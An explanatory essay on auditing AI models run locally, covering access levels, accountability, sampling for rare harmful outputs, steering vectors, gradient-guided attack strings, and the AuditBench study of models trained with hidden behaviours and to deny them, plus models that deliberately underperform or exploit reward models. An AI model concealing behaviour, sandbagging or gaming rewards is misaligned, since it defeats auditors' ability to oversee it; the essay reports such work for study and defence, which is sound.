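# Auditing AI models that run locally

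## What it means to audit a model that runs locally

A local AI model runs on hardware that the person or organisation using it controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a server in a university's machine room. Most people know AI through hosted models, which stay on their provider's computers and answer over the internet. Auditing either kind means examining it in a structured way against stated criteria and reporting the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the practice with American car regulation, in which one federal agency checks vehicles against safety standards and another checks the fuel economy figures that manufacturers publish. The auditor may be an employee, a hired outsider, or someone with no tie to the organisation, such as a regulator or a journalist.

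Small size, published weights and local operation often don't go together, and being able to inspect a model does not necessarily make anyone accountable for it. People who favour local models often overlook these distinctions when they argue that such models are easier to audit. They reason that a hosted model is hidden from its users and can change overnight, while a model on a user's own disk stays the same, and anyone with the file can test it or take it apart. They conclude that local models, especially small ones with published weights, should be easier to inspect, and the people behind them easier to hold to account.

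### The file and the memory it needs

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which together with a comparatively short program determine what the model computes from a given text. Running the model to produce outputs, called inference, doesn't change the weights, so two people with the same file can test the same model months apart.

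A model's weights are rarely the whole product. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes JAMN Bot, a mobile assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. It runs on a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family and retrieves relevant policy text before it answers. An auditor who had only the weights could not explain a wrong answer that came from an outdated policy document.

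Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. Full fine-tuning changes the model's weights and produces another complete file. A method that takes less computing power trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is added to the original model and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Laboratory-Scale AI* (Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024) reports that for one 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a fully fine-tuned copy takes up about 13.5 GB and an adapter about 260 MB. An auditor has to know whether an adapter is present, because a file about one-fiftieth the size of the model can change how it behaves.

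Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually train at 32 or 16 bits per weight, and users then run the model at 8, 4 or even 2, at some cost in fidelity. The saving follows from a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 2 GB, which fits on a recent phone, while one with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 2 TB, which is too much for any laptop. The rule covers only the weights, and the software also needs some working memory, which increases with the length of the text. The rule still predicts real cases well. It gives 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits, close to the figure Wolfe and colleagues report. Apple (2025) described an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, trained to work with 2-bit weights. If every weight took 2 bits, the weights would take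 about 0.75 GB.

What counts as a small model depends largely on how much memory the machine has. *HARISSA* (2026) puts the limit for a laptop or phone at a few billion parameters. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, points to a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family that runs at useful speed on a MacBook Pro. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would need 17.5 GB of memory.

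Ordinarily all of a model's weights must fit in working memory while it runs, but engineers have also found a way to loosen this limit. In June 2026 Apple announced a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices that stays in flash storage, the slower but larger memory where a phone keeps photographs. For each request, the device loads a selection of the weights and computes with 1 to 4 billion of them. If each weight took 4 bits, for example, the model would take up 10 GB of storage, and its active weights would take up at most 2 GB of working memory. Different requests can use different parts of the model, so an auditor who tries only one kind of request will leave some of the weights untested.

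### Small, open and local

"Open" needs the most care of the three words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by an international group of researchers, describes a range of release options, from least to most open. Some models can't be used by anyone outside the company. Others are available through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download, and fully open models are released with their training data and code as well. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, because the developers don't release the data and training code. *OPEN-1B* (2026) sets a stricter standard than full release, because an outsider can confirm how the training went only if the developers also used operations that someone else can reproduce exactly.

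The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* counts open-weight models as more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the market in 2025. Many are large. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. At 16 bits per parameter it would take up 5.56 TB, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, or the memory of about seventy data-centre processors with 80 GB each. The download is smaller, at 1.56 TB according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), which implies between 4 and 5 bits per parameter. *Unjamming Deferrals* describes Kimi K3 and its peers as out of reach for most institutions. Anyone may inspect Kimi K3, but most would have to rent the hardware to do so.

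A model can also be local without being open. Google's Chrome browser downloads the Gemini Nano model onto users' computers for tasks such as summarising and proofreading. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, reports that the install takes about 4 GB and that some users were annoyed to find that Chrome had downloaded a multi-gigabyte file, weights.bin, without their asking. Google still controls the model once it is on the user's disk. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser picks a version with roughly 2 or 4 billion parameters to suit the hardware, checks for a new model at startup and for new adapters daily, switches to updates without interruption, and deletes the model when disk space runs low. A web developer's code cannot detect which version is in use, though a person can look it up on an internal page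 of the browser. Apple's on-device models seem to be similar. Covebase's unofficial guide, *Apple Foundation Models*, describes their weights as proprietary, with access only through Apple's own software.

A small open model does not have to run locally. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that companies offer cheap access to open-weight models on their own servers, so researchers do not have to run the models themselves. A customer of such a service can study the published file but has to trust that the company is using the same file to produce the answers.

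Three arrangements matter most for auditing. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights, receives every prompt, and can change or retire the model at any time. With an open-weight model on the user's own machine, the user holds the weights and chooses the version, and the prompts can stay on that machine. With a closed on-device model, such as Gemini Nano in Chrome, the model runs on the user's hardware, so the prompts can stay private, but the maker controls the version, can change it from week to week, and has not offered the weights for study.

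### What an auditor can get at

Where a model runs does not determine how much of it an auditor can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access.

Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model assigns to each candidate for the next word. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, and its gradients (which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests, and an auditor can have it with or without the weights.

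The table below condenses a longer one by Casper and colleagues.

| Kind of test | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running test questions; searching by hand for inputs that cause failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated attacks that use output probabilities | No | Yes, where the auditor can see them | Yes | No |
| Automated attacks that use gradients | No | No | Yes | No |
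| Studying the model's internal workings | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewing training data, code and methods | No | No | No | Yes |

Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate form, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. A company that would refuse to hand over the weights might accept this arrangement.

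Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and has a machine to run it on gets white-box access immediately, without asking permission. With a hosted model, outsiders usually get black-box access and perhaps some grey-box access. But downloading a model provides only part of the outside-the-box access an auditor might want. Developers often publish some documentation with the weights, but how much they reveal varies. Moonshot AI issued a technical report on Kimi K3, for instance, but as Wallstreetcn notes, it did not disclose how much data it trained the model on. An auditor who also wants the training data and code needs a fully open release. With a closed on-device model, an ordinary user has only black-box access, even though the model file is stored on their device.

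People disagree about how much access an audit needs, and companies have an interest in the answer. Casper and colleagues record that Google, lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated and argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than queries alone. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, and they see several advantages in it: the same test works on any system, it still works after the developer changes the training, it costs less, and a bad output undeniably came from the system under test. They think full access to the learning pipeline is often unnecessary, but they concede that outputs alone cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Neither paper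 claims that queries alone are enough for every audit. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditor had.

### Who answers, and to whom

Accountability is a looser word than audit, and people often use it to mean little more than openness. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, so that one can check whether it exists in a given case. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

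Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet can be very effective in getting a wrong put right. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. He also distinguishes transparency from accountability. Openness may give a forum the information it needs, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

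Suppose a town council runs an open-weight model on its own server to rank applications for housing, and the model places disabled applicants too low. An auditor with the weights can demonstrate the pattern, repeat the test in front of witnesses, and perhaps find which details in an application cause it. This evidence is valuable, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the ranking, and it is unclear who should. One company trained the model, a contractor may have fine-tuned it on the council's past decisions, and an official decided to use it. The model cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense, because that actor is a person or an organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists as an open problem that it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

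Conversely, the provider of a hosted model would be accountable on Bovens's definition if a regulator had the legal power to question and fine it, even if no outsider ever saw the model's weights. Inspection helps a forum judge whether an explanation is true, but the duty to explain and the power to act on a bad explanation have to come from law, contract or public pressure.

### The case for small open models, and the doubts

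Advocates of small open models tend to start with what closed models lack. Wolfe and colleagues, writing about government, research and healthcare, regard closed commercial models as "incompatible with requirements for transparency, privacy, adaptability, and standards of evidence". Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, expects that a move to local open-weight models would give users "a great deal more control over the models themselves", along with more visibility into how they are used. *Unjamming Deferrals* argues that local open-weight models "allow behaviour verification due to fixed model files", while a provider can withdraw a hosted model that an institution depends on. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where models' data comes from, says that published weights permit "external scrutiny" and that running them on private hardware makes the flow of data fully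 traceable. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* concludes that closed models in their current state are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models.

None of this matters much if small models can't do the work. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) argues that they can handle well-defined administrative tasks. Wolfe and colleagues tested the idea on models from 2023, using a single low-cost graphics processor. On a climate fact-checking task, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4-Turbo, with three worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, reached 0.72. Running the test set cost 31 cents on the small model and $2.65 on GPT-4-Turbo without the examples. The models are old now, but the result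 still suggests that a narrow task may not need a large model.

An audit may not need the model's weights. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and the ability to send queries carried out a routine audit of clinical prediction networks from start to finish without the model file, which suggests that a vendor could submit to such an audit and keep its weights secret. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), a study of models for the German public sector, found size an insufficient guide to suitability. When Wolfe and colleagues tested how well models recognised toxic comments, they found more bias in their small open models than in the closed ones. They also acknowledge that the data behind open models is sometimes opaque. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) favours local deployment but warns that "Compactness is not a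 substitute for safety discipline". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out risks of publishing weights: users can strip out safeguards more easily, developers have more trouble monitoring what people do with the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Raffel shares the worry about misuse but rejects keeping models closed as the remedy. He also objects that running a local model still means choosing among a bewildering number of models, quantised versions and programs to run them, which is a lot to ask of the ordinary users whom local models are supposed to put in control.

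## What auditors can test when they hold the weights

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model has sole control of a running copy and can observe its internal activity. Experiments so far suggest that this control matters at least as much as the internal view, which advocates of white-box audits tend to emphasize. Some of the most successful tests don't examine the model's internal activity but still require freedoms that hosted services restrict.

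### A copy under the auditor's control

A downloaded file doesn't change, so a sceptic can repeat an auditor's test exactly. Tests that rely on hosted models may not be exactly repeatable. *Computation, not weight access*, which used hosted GPT models as auditors, acknowledges that those services may change, and its experiments lost several runs to capacity errors and dropped connections. A local auditor still has to pick the right file, because a 4-bit copy and the 16-bit original have different weights and may fail on different inputs.

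An auditor can test a local model without anyone's approval and without revealing the tests. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows an auditor's test cases can change the model's answers to those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. The developer of a downloaded model never receives the test prompts, though it can still train for well-known public tests before release. Local testing also lets the auditor test the model without any filters around it. If a hosted service refuses a request, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the text.

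Auditors who hold the weights can test a model freely, but they have to supply the hardware to run it. Small models need less hardware, which makes it practical to question them hundreds of thousands of times.

### How many prompts a rare failure takes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts that its users send. If an auditor draws n prompts at random from the same population, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs that number to fall to 0.05, which gives

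n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, n is 299. For 1 in 100,000 it is about 300,000, and for 1 in a million about 3 million. When p is small, n is very close to 3 ÷ p. Running 300,000 prompts at one per second would take three and a half days, which is slow but possible on one's own machine. Failures this rare still matter for a popular model, because at a million prompts a day, a 1-in-100,000 failure would occur about ten times a day.

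If the model passes all 300,000 prompts, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000 for prompts like those in the test. The result is almost no evidence about other kinds of prompts, such as ones containing a secret trigger phrase. Measuring the failure rate takes far more prompts than finding one failure. For a standard error of 10% of the failure rate p, an auditor needs roughly 100 ÷ p prompts, or 10 million if p is 1 in 100,000.

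Testing each prompt only once can also miss rare failures. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to each of five small open-weight models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always taking the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition also changed which models looked safer, as Llama-3.1-8B compared well with Qwen2.5-7B only until about 1,000 answers per request.

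These percentages depend heavily on the judge, another language model that graded the answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers would mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the higher figures may still include false alarms.

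### Guided search

Holding the weights allows an auditor to find rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues did it by deliberately making the model worse. They recorded the model's internal activity on sets of safe and unsafe examples and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activity while it writes makes harmful answers more likely. They then sampled from the steered model and corrected for the steering:

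estimated probability of harm = (1 ÷ k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of P(original) ÷ P(steered)

Here k is the number of answers sampled, and the two P's are the probabilities that the original and steered models assign to the same answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the steered model is 10,000 times more likely than the original to give each harmful answer. If 50 out of 500 steered answers are harmful, each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, and the estimate is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

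The correction works well only if the steered model fails in roughly the ways the original would. If the steering is too strong, the model writes answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes noisy. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the steered model with the original, or steered only the first part of an answer and let the original finish it. They used a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

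Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas by the earlier formula an auditor sampling at random would need about 30,000 to be fairly sure of seeing one failure. The same saving at 1 in 100,000 would cut 300,000 samples to between 15,000 and 30,000. This is an extrapolation, because the ordinary sampling used as the check stopped at 10,000 answers per request, and the comparison left out requests where that sampling found no harm. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to confirm by ordinary sampling.

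An estimate for one wording is also a poor guide to the risk from another. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes went from about 1 in a million to 19%. They therefore estimated the risk for many wordings. If a share F of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Estimates from 30% of their 7,725 rephrased requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% fairly well.

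*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare failures occur without changing the model. The method starts many answers, pauses at intervals, and devotes more of the remaining computation to the unfinished answers where the model's internal activity suggests that a failure is coming. It needs no extra training, but it requires access to that internal activity.

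Other methods search for the prompt. In a gradient-guided search, the auditor chooses an output that the model should never produce and adds filler text to a prompt. The gradients indicate which replacements for the filler would make that output more likely. The auditor's program tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Casper and colleagues note that gradients are a rougher guide for text than for images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. The search often produces strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Some strings found on open models have also worked against hosted models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

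A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it, and an unsuccessful search proves even less. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one kind of search over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest failures, which makes the estimated probability zero. Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box searches, including evolutionary algorithms and handwritten prompts, compete with gradient methods on language models.

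### AuditBench

All of these methods require the auditor to know what a failure looks like. In many audits nobody knows, so the auditor has to discover what is wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder task with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include inventing citations on AI safety topics, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

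The 56 models combine the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess. Some models learned to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while others were trained with a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that confess.

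The investigator was an automated agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small hosted model. It questioned each target, writing up to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) itself, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct, which is a generous standard. The agent investigated every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, the simplest of which was plain chat.

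| What the investigator could use | Success rate | What the tool requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% | Ordinary messages |
| Text completion in bulk | 58.0% | Raw text with no chat formatting |
| User sampling in bulk | 53.2% | Control over the markers between turns |
| Prefilling in bulk | 51.6% | Control over how the reply begins |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% | As above |
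| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | Ordinary messages |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | The weights |

In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion drops the chat format, and the model continues a piece of text. For the bulk versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with this behaviour.

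The white-box tools were two kinds of steering and three ways of reading internal activity. Sparse autoencoders break the activity into features that people can label. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if its computation stopped partway. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activity in plain language. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and learned to hide it by imitation, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one such model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either bulk prefilling or bulk text completion. On the KTO models, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty generally made results worse, because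 steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent then investigated those faults.

The hardest targets were trained on transcripts and with KTO. Success on them averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. If real hidden behaviour resembles that of these models, neither inspecting a model's internals nor controlling the text has helped much yet.

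AuditBench does not settle how much white-box access helps auditors. The three reading tools gave the agent a fixed analysis of 50 general prompts, so it could not use them to test its own suspicions. The best black-box tools used a second model to do much of the work, while none of the white-box tools had equivalent help. The agent also used its tools badly, and it never tried one-at-a-time text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a stronger investigator might get more out of the same evidence. But they also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that arose naturally.

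At least one weights-based tool has scored higher. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used models with known planted behaviours to train a single adapter that makes such models describe what they have learned. With the adapter attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in the training data for the KTO models, retrained the affected ones and repeated every experiment. The 58.0% for text completion is a corrected figure and the 59% probably isn't, so it is hard to say whether the adapter is still ahead.

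Nobody has shown that smaller AuditBench models are easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues released versions based on Qwen3 14B and confirmed that they display the planted behaviours and rarely confess, but reported no investigations of them. Shenoy and colleagues offer some evidence that smaller models are harder to audit. In a separate test on the Qwen3 family, their adapter drew out correct descriptions 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. The adapter depends on a model's ability to describe itself, so it may work less well on models that are worse at describing things.

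Earlier audits of this sort relied on people. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which four teams examined a model with a concealed aim. The model had learned to exploit errors in its reward model, a separate model that scores a language model's answers during training. Three teams discovered the aim. AuditBench uses an automated agent instead because four teams and one model are too few to show which kind of access matters most, and a team that knows the answer cannot play again. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a reconstruction of the same model. The adapter brought out 16 of 52 odd behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim that connected them.

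Auditors with full access have also failed. In another 2025 game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, they had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, some of which used the models' internals or further training, could not do this reliably. With their adapter, the two underperforming models described such behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but models with other planted behaviours also did so in 15.8%. The adapter's output is therefore a reason to investigate further and not much more.

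### Black-box tools that need a local copy

AuditBench counts a tool as black-box if it does not read or alter the model's internal activity. Its three best tools meet that definition, but they also need control over the exact text that the model continues. The model receives a chat as one long document, with special markers showing where each turn starts and stops. Someone running a model locally can write the whole document, including the markers, while a hosted service usually accepts a list of messages and adds the markers itself. Sheshadri and colleagues compare their plain-chat condition, which scored 35.5%, to what most hosted services offer.

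Anthropic's API shows how this control can disappear. The company used to recommend prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. But Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno. Anthropic's current API reference states that, on models without prefill, a request ending in a half-written reply returns an error. The API also requires every message to have a role, such as user or assistant, so there is no obvious way to send raw text or have the model write the user's next turn.

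Under a newer policy described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, no API customer using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 can edit the messages or instructions around a record of the model's reasoning during a conversation. Anthropic wants to stop others from copying its models by training on their output, and says it still supports legitimate uses by other means. But replaying a conversation with one earlier message changed is a basic auditing experiment. These rules are Anthropic's, and a firm that hosts someone else's open-weight model may allow more.

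The gap between 35.5% and 58.0% is therefore partly due to the difference between hosted and local access. How much is unclear, since bulk prompting also matters, and the same three tools gave no advantage when the agent had to use them one prompt at a time. AuditBench did not include the obvious comparison, a tool that sends varied ordinary messages in bulk. An auditor of a hosted model could build one, but it would require many queries.

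### Fine-tuning as a test

Developers often train a model to withhold an ability that it still has. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model in the same way and check which withheld abilities return. This test is realistic for an open-weight model because any user can do the same.

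Fine-tuning a model to reveal a hidden behaviour can also teach it that behaviour. If a model starts giving dangerous advice after an auditor has trained it on dangerous advice, the auditor learns little about whether it would have done so before. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) address this by restricting how much the model can learn. They write a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour and train on them briefly, usually for 100 steps, while allowing only a small random share of the weights to change. They then divide the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after unrestricted training. A ratio near 1 means that the restricted training produced the behaviour about as strongly as unrestricted training did, which suggests that the behaviour was already present. They run the same procedure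 on a comparison model or an unrelated behaviour, because the ratio means little without a baseline.

Kane and colleagues first tried the method on five 8-billion-parameter models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks, half of them using prefilling, could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. Training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five cases, even though the training examples never mentioned the trigger. The method also distinguished seven of the 14-billion-parameter AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, using examples that were only related to each hidden behaviour. But the researchers had chosen those seven partly because their behaviour was already fairly clear.

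They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it had no way to do so. Other researchers had discovered this through a very large search over prompts, which found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Because the weights were public, neither group needed Alibaba's consent to look for faults in its model or publish them.

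The method is seriously limited as a way to discover behaviours, because the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write examples of it. It also struggled with one of the five planted behaviours (leaving tasks unfinished) when the only models available for comparison were other misbehaving ones. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They point out that a provider could offer this kind of limited fine-tuning through its API without releasing the weights.

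### When questions are enough

*Computation, not weight access* provides the best evidence that auditors can work without the weights. Its networks predicted deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. One network was trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. A language model with a calculator found this group in all three runs where it could see the weights and all three where it could only request predictions. It also found every relationship that the experimenters had planted in other networks, with or without the weights. Repairing a network was the only task that required the weights, and the one the language model did worst. A simple script with access only to predictions found roughly the right group in under a second, though its designers knew what sort of group to look for.

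These networks had at most 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, each a number or a yes-or-no answer, so a program can cover the range of inputs thoroughly. A language model with 4 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger, and nobody can list every text a user might type into it. The result transfers best to narrow models with well-defined inputs, including much of the software that hospitals and banks use. The study also contrasts its findings with those of Nusrat and Nusrat, who limited the number of queries and found that reading the weights worked better. Running a model locally removes most limits on queries, so an auditor has less need to read the weights.

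Bias in language models is a case where asking is harder. The usual test takes an application, changes "he" to "she" or swaps the name, and compares the decisions. A model may ignore those words and still infer gender from a hobby or an occupation. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, therefore change the model's internal representation of gender and leave the text alone. They remove explicit mentions of gender from the application, then adjust the model's activity at one layer:

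new activity = old activity − its component along the gender direction + λ × the gender vector

Auditors vary λ between −1 and 1 and measure how much the model's decision changes. If a lending model ignores gender, its credit ratings should barely change. In simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis, this method consistently showed that models depended heavily on protected characteristics such as gender, even where the usual word-swapping test suggested little or no bias.

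A lender might object that no real applicant arrives with an altered internal representation, so the test shows only what the model could do. Cyberey and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by checking that steering had little effect on other relevant facts about an applicant, and by confirming the bias with a second black-box test that changed the text in a different way. The second test showed that questions alone could expose the bias, but looking inside the model had given the auditors reason to distrust the first set of questions.

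Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can help auditors show that a fault is absent. A finite set of questions can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes users who say they are conservative from those who say they are liberal, the model has no basis for treating them differently. That would be stronger evidence than any number of fair-looking answers. In practice, the auditor can show only that one method of reading the activity found no difference, and a better method might find one.

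Internal evidence can also make a weak audit look thorough. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For some reports, the model was also given data about another model's internal activity as it processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo supplied data from a different passage without telling the report-writing model. It cited the irrelevant data almost as often as the relevant data, and 39 of the 60 control reports were mostly correct about the policy while seriously misusing the internal evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence might be weak. The experiment shows that a reader cannot judge a white-box finding by how well the rest of the report reads, so auditors should back such findings with a test of the audited model's actual answers, as Cyberey and colleagues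 did. It doesn't show that internal evidence is useless elsewhere, because this task could be done from the passage alone.

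## Whether smaller models are easier to understand from the inside

Internal evidence is useful only to an auditor who can interpret it. Small models take far fewer resources to examine than large ones, but whether an auditor can tell what each part of a model does seems to depend more on how developers designed and trained it than on its size. A small model may also have fewer abilities to check, though size is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do.

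### How researchers take a model apart

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons, which respond to patterns in that information and add to it. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with 28 heads in each.

A circuit is a set of components that together perform one identifiable task. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom got to the shop, Tom handed a pen to" with "Ann". To do this, the model has to keep track of both names, recognize that Tom is the giver, and copy the other name to the end of the sentence. The circuit includes attention heads that copy names, heads that reduce attention to the repeated name, and backup heads that can take over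 if the name-copying heads are disabled.

Researchers find circuits largely by ablation, which means removing a part to see what breaks. Usually they set the part's output to zero. For the sentence above they would measure

preference = model's score for "Ann" − model's score for "Tom"

If removing one attention head lowers the model's preference from 2.0 to 0.4, the preference has fallen by 80%. This method can understate a head's importance, because a backup head may take over when it is removed. It can also overstate a part's role in the task, because the model may need that part for everything it does, just as a spreadsheet needs the computer to be plugged in.

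Neurons would be the obvious parts to label, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. Suppose a tiny model has only two neurons and must record three features: whether a text is in French, whether it contains code, and whether it is about cats. It can give each feature its own pair of neuron values, pointing in directions 120 degrees apart:

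French = (1, 0)

code = (−0.5, 0.87)

cats = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two results and replaces any negative total with 0. A text with only the French feature gives 1 for French and −0.5 for the others, which becomes 0, so the reading is exactly right. A French text that contains code sets the neurons to (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two features' pairs, and both features come out at 0.5, half their proper strength. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But an auditor who watches only the second neuron sees it rise for code and fall for cats, and may decide that its behavior makes no sense.

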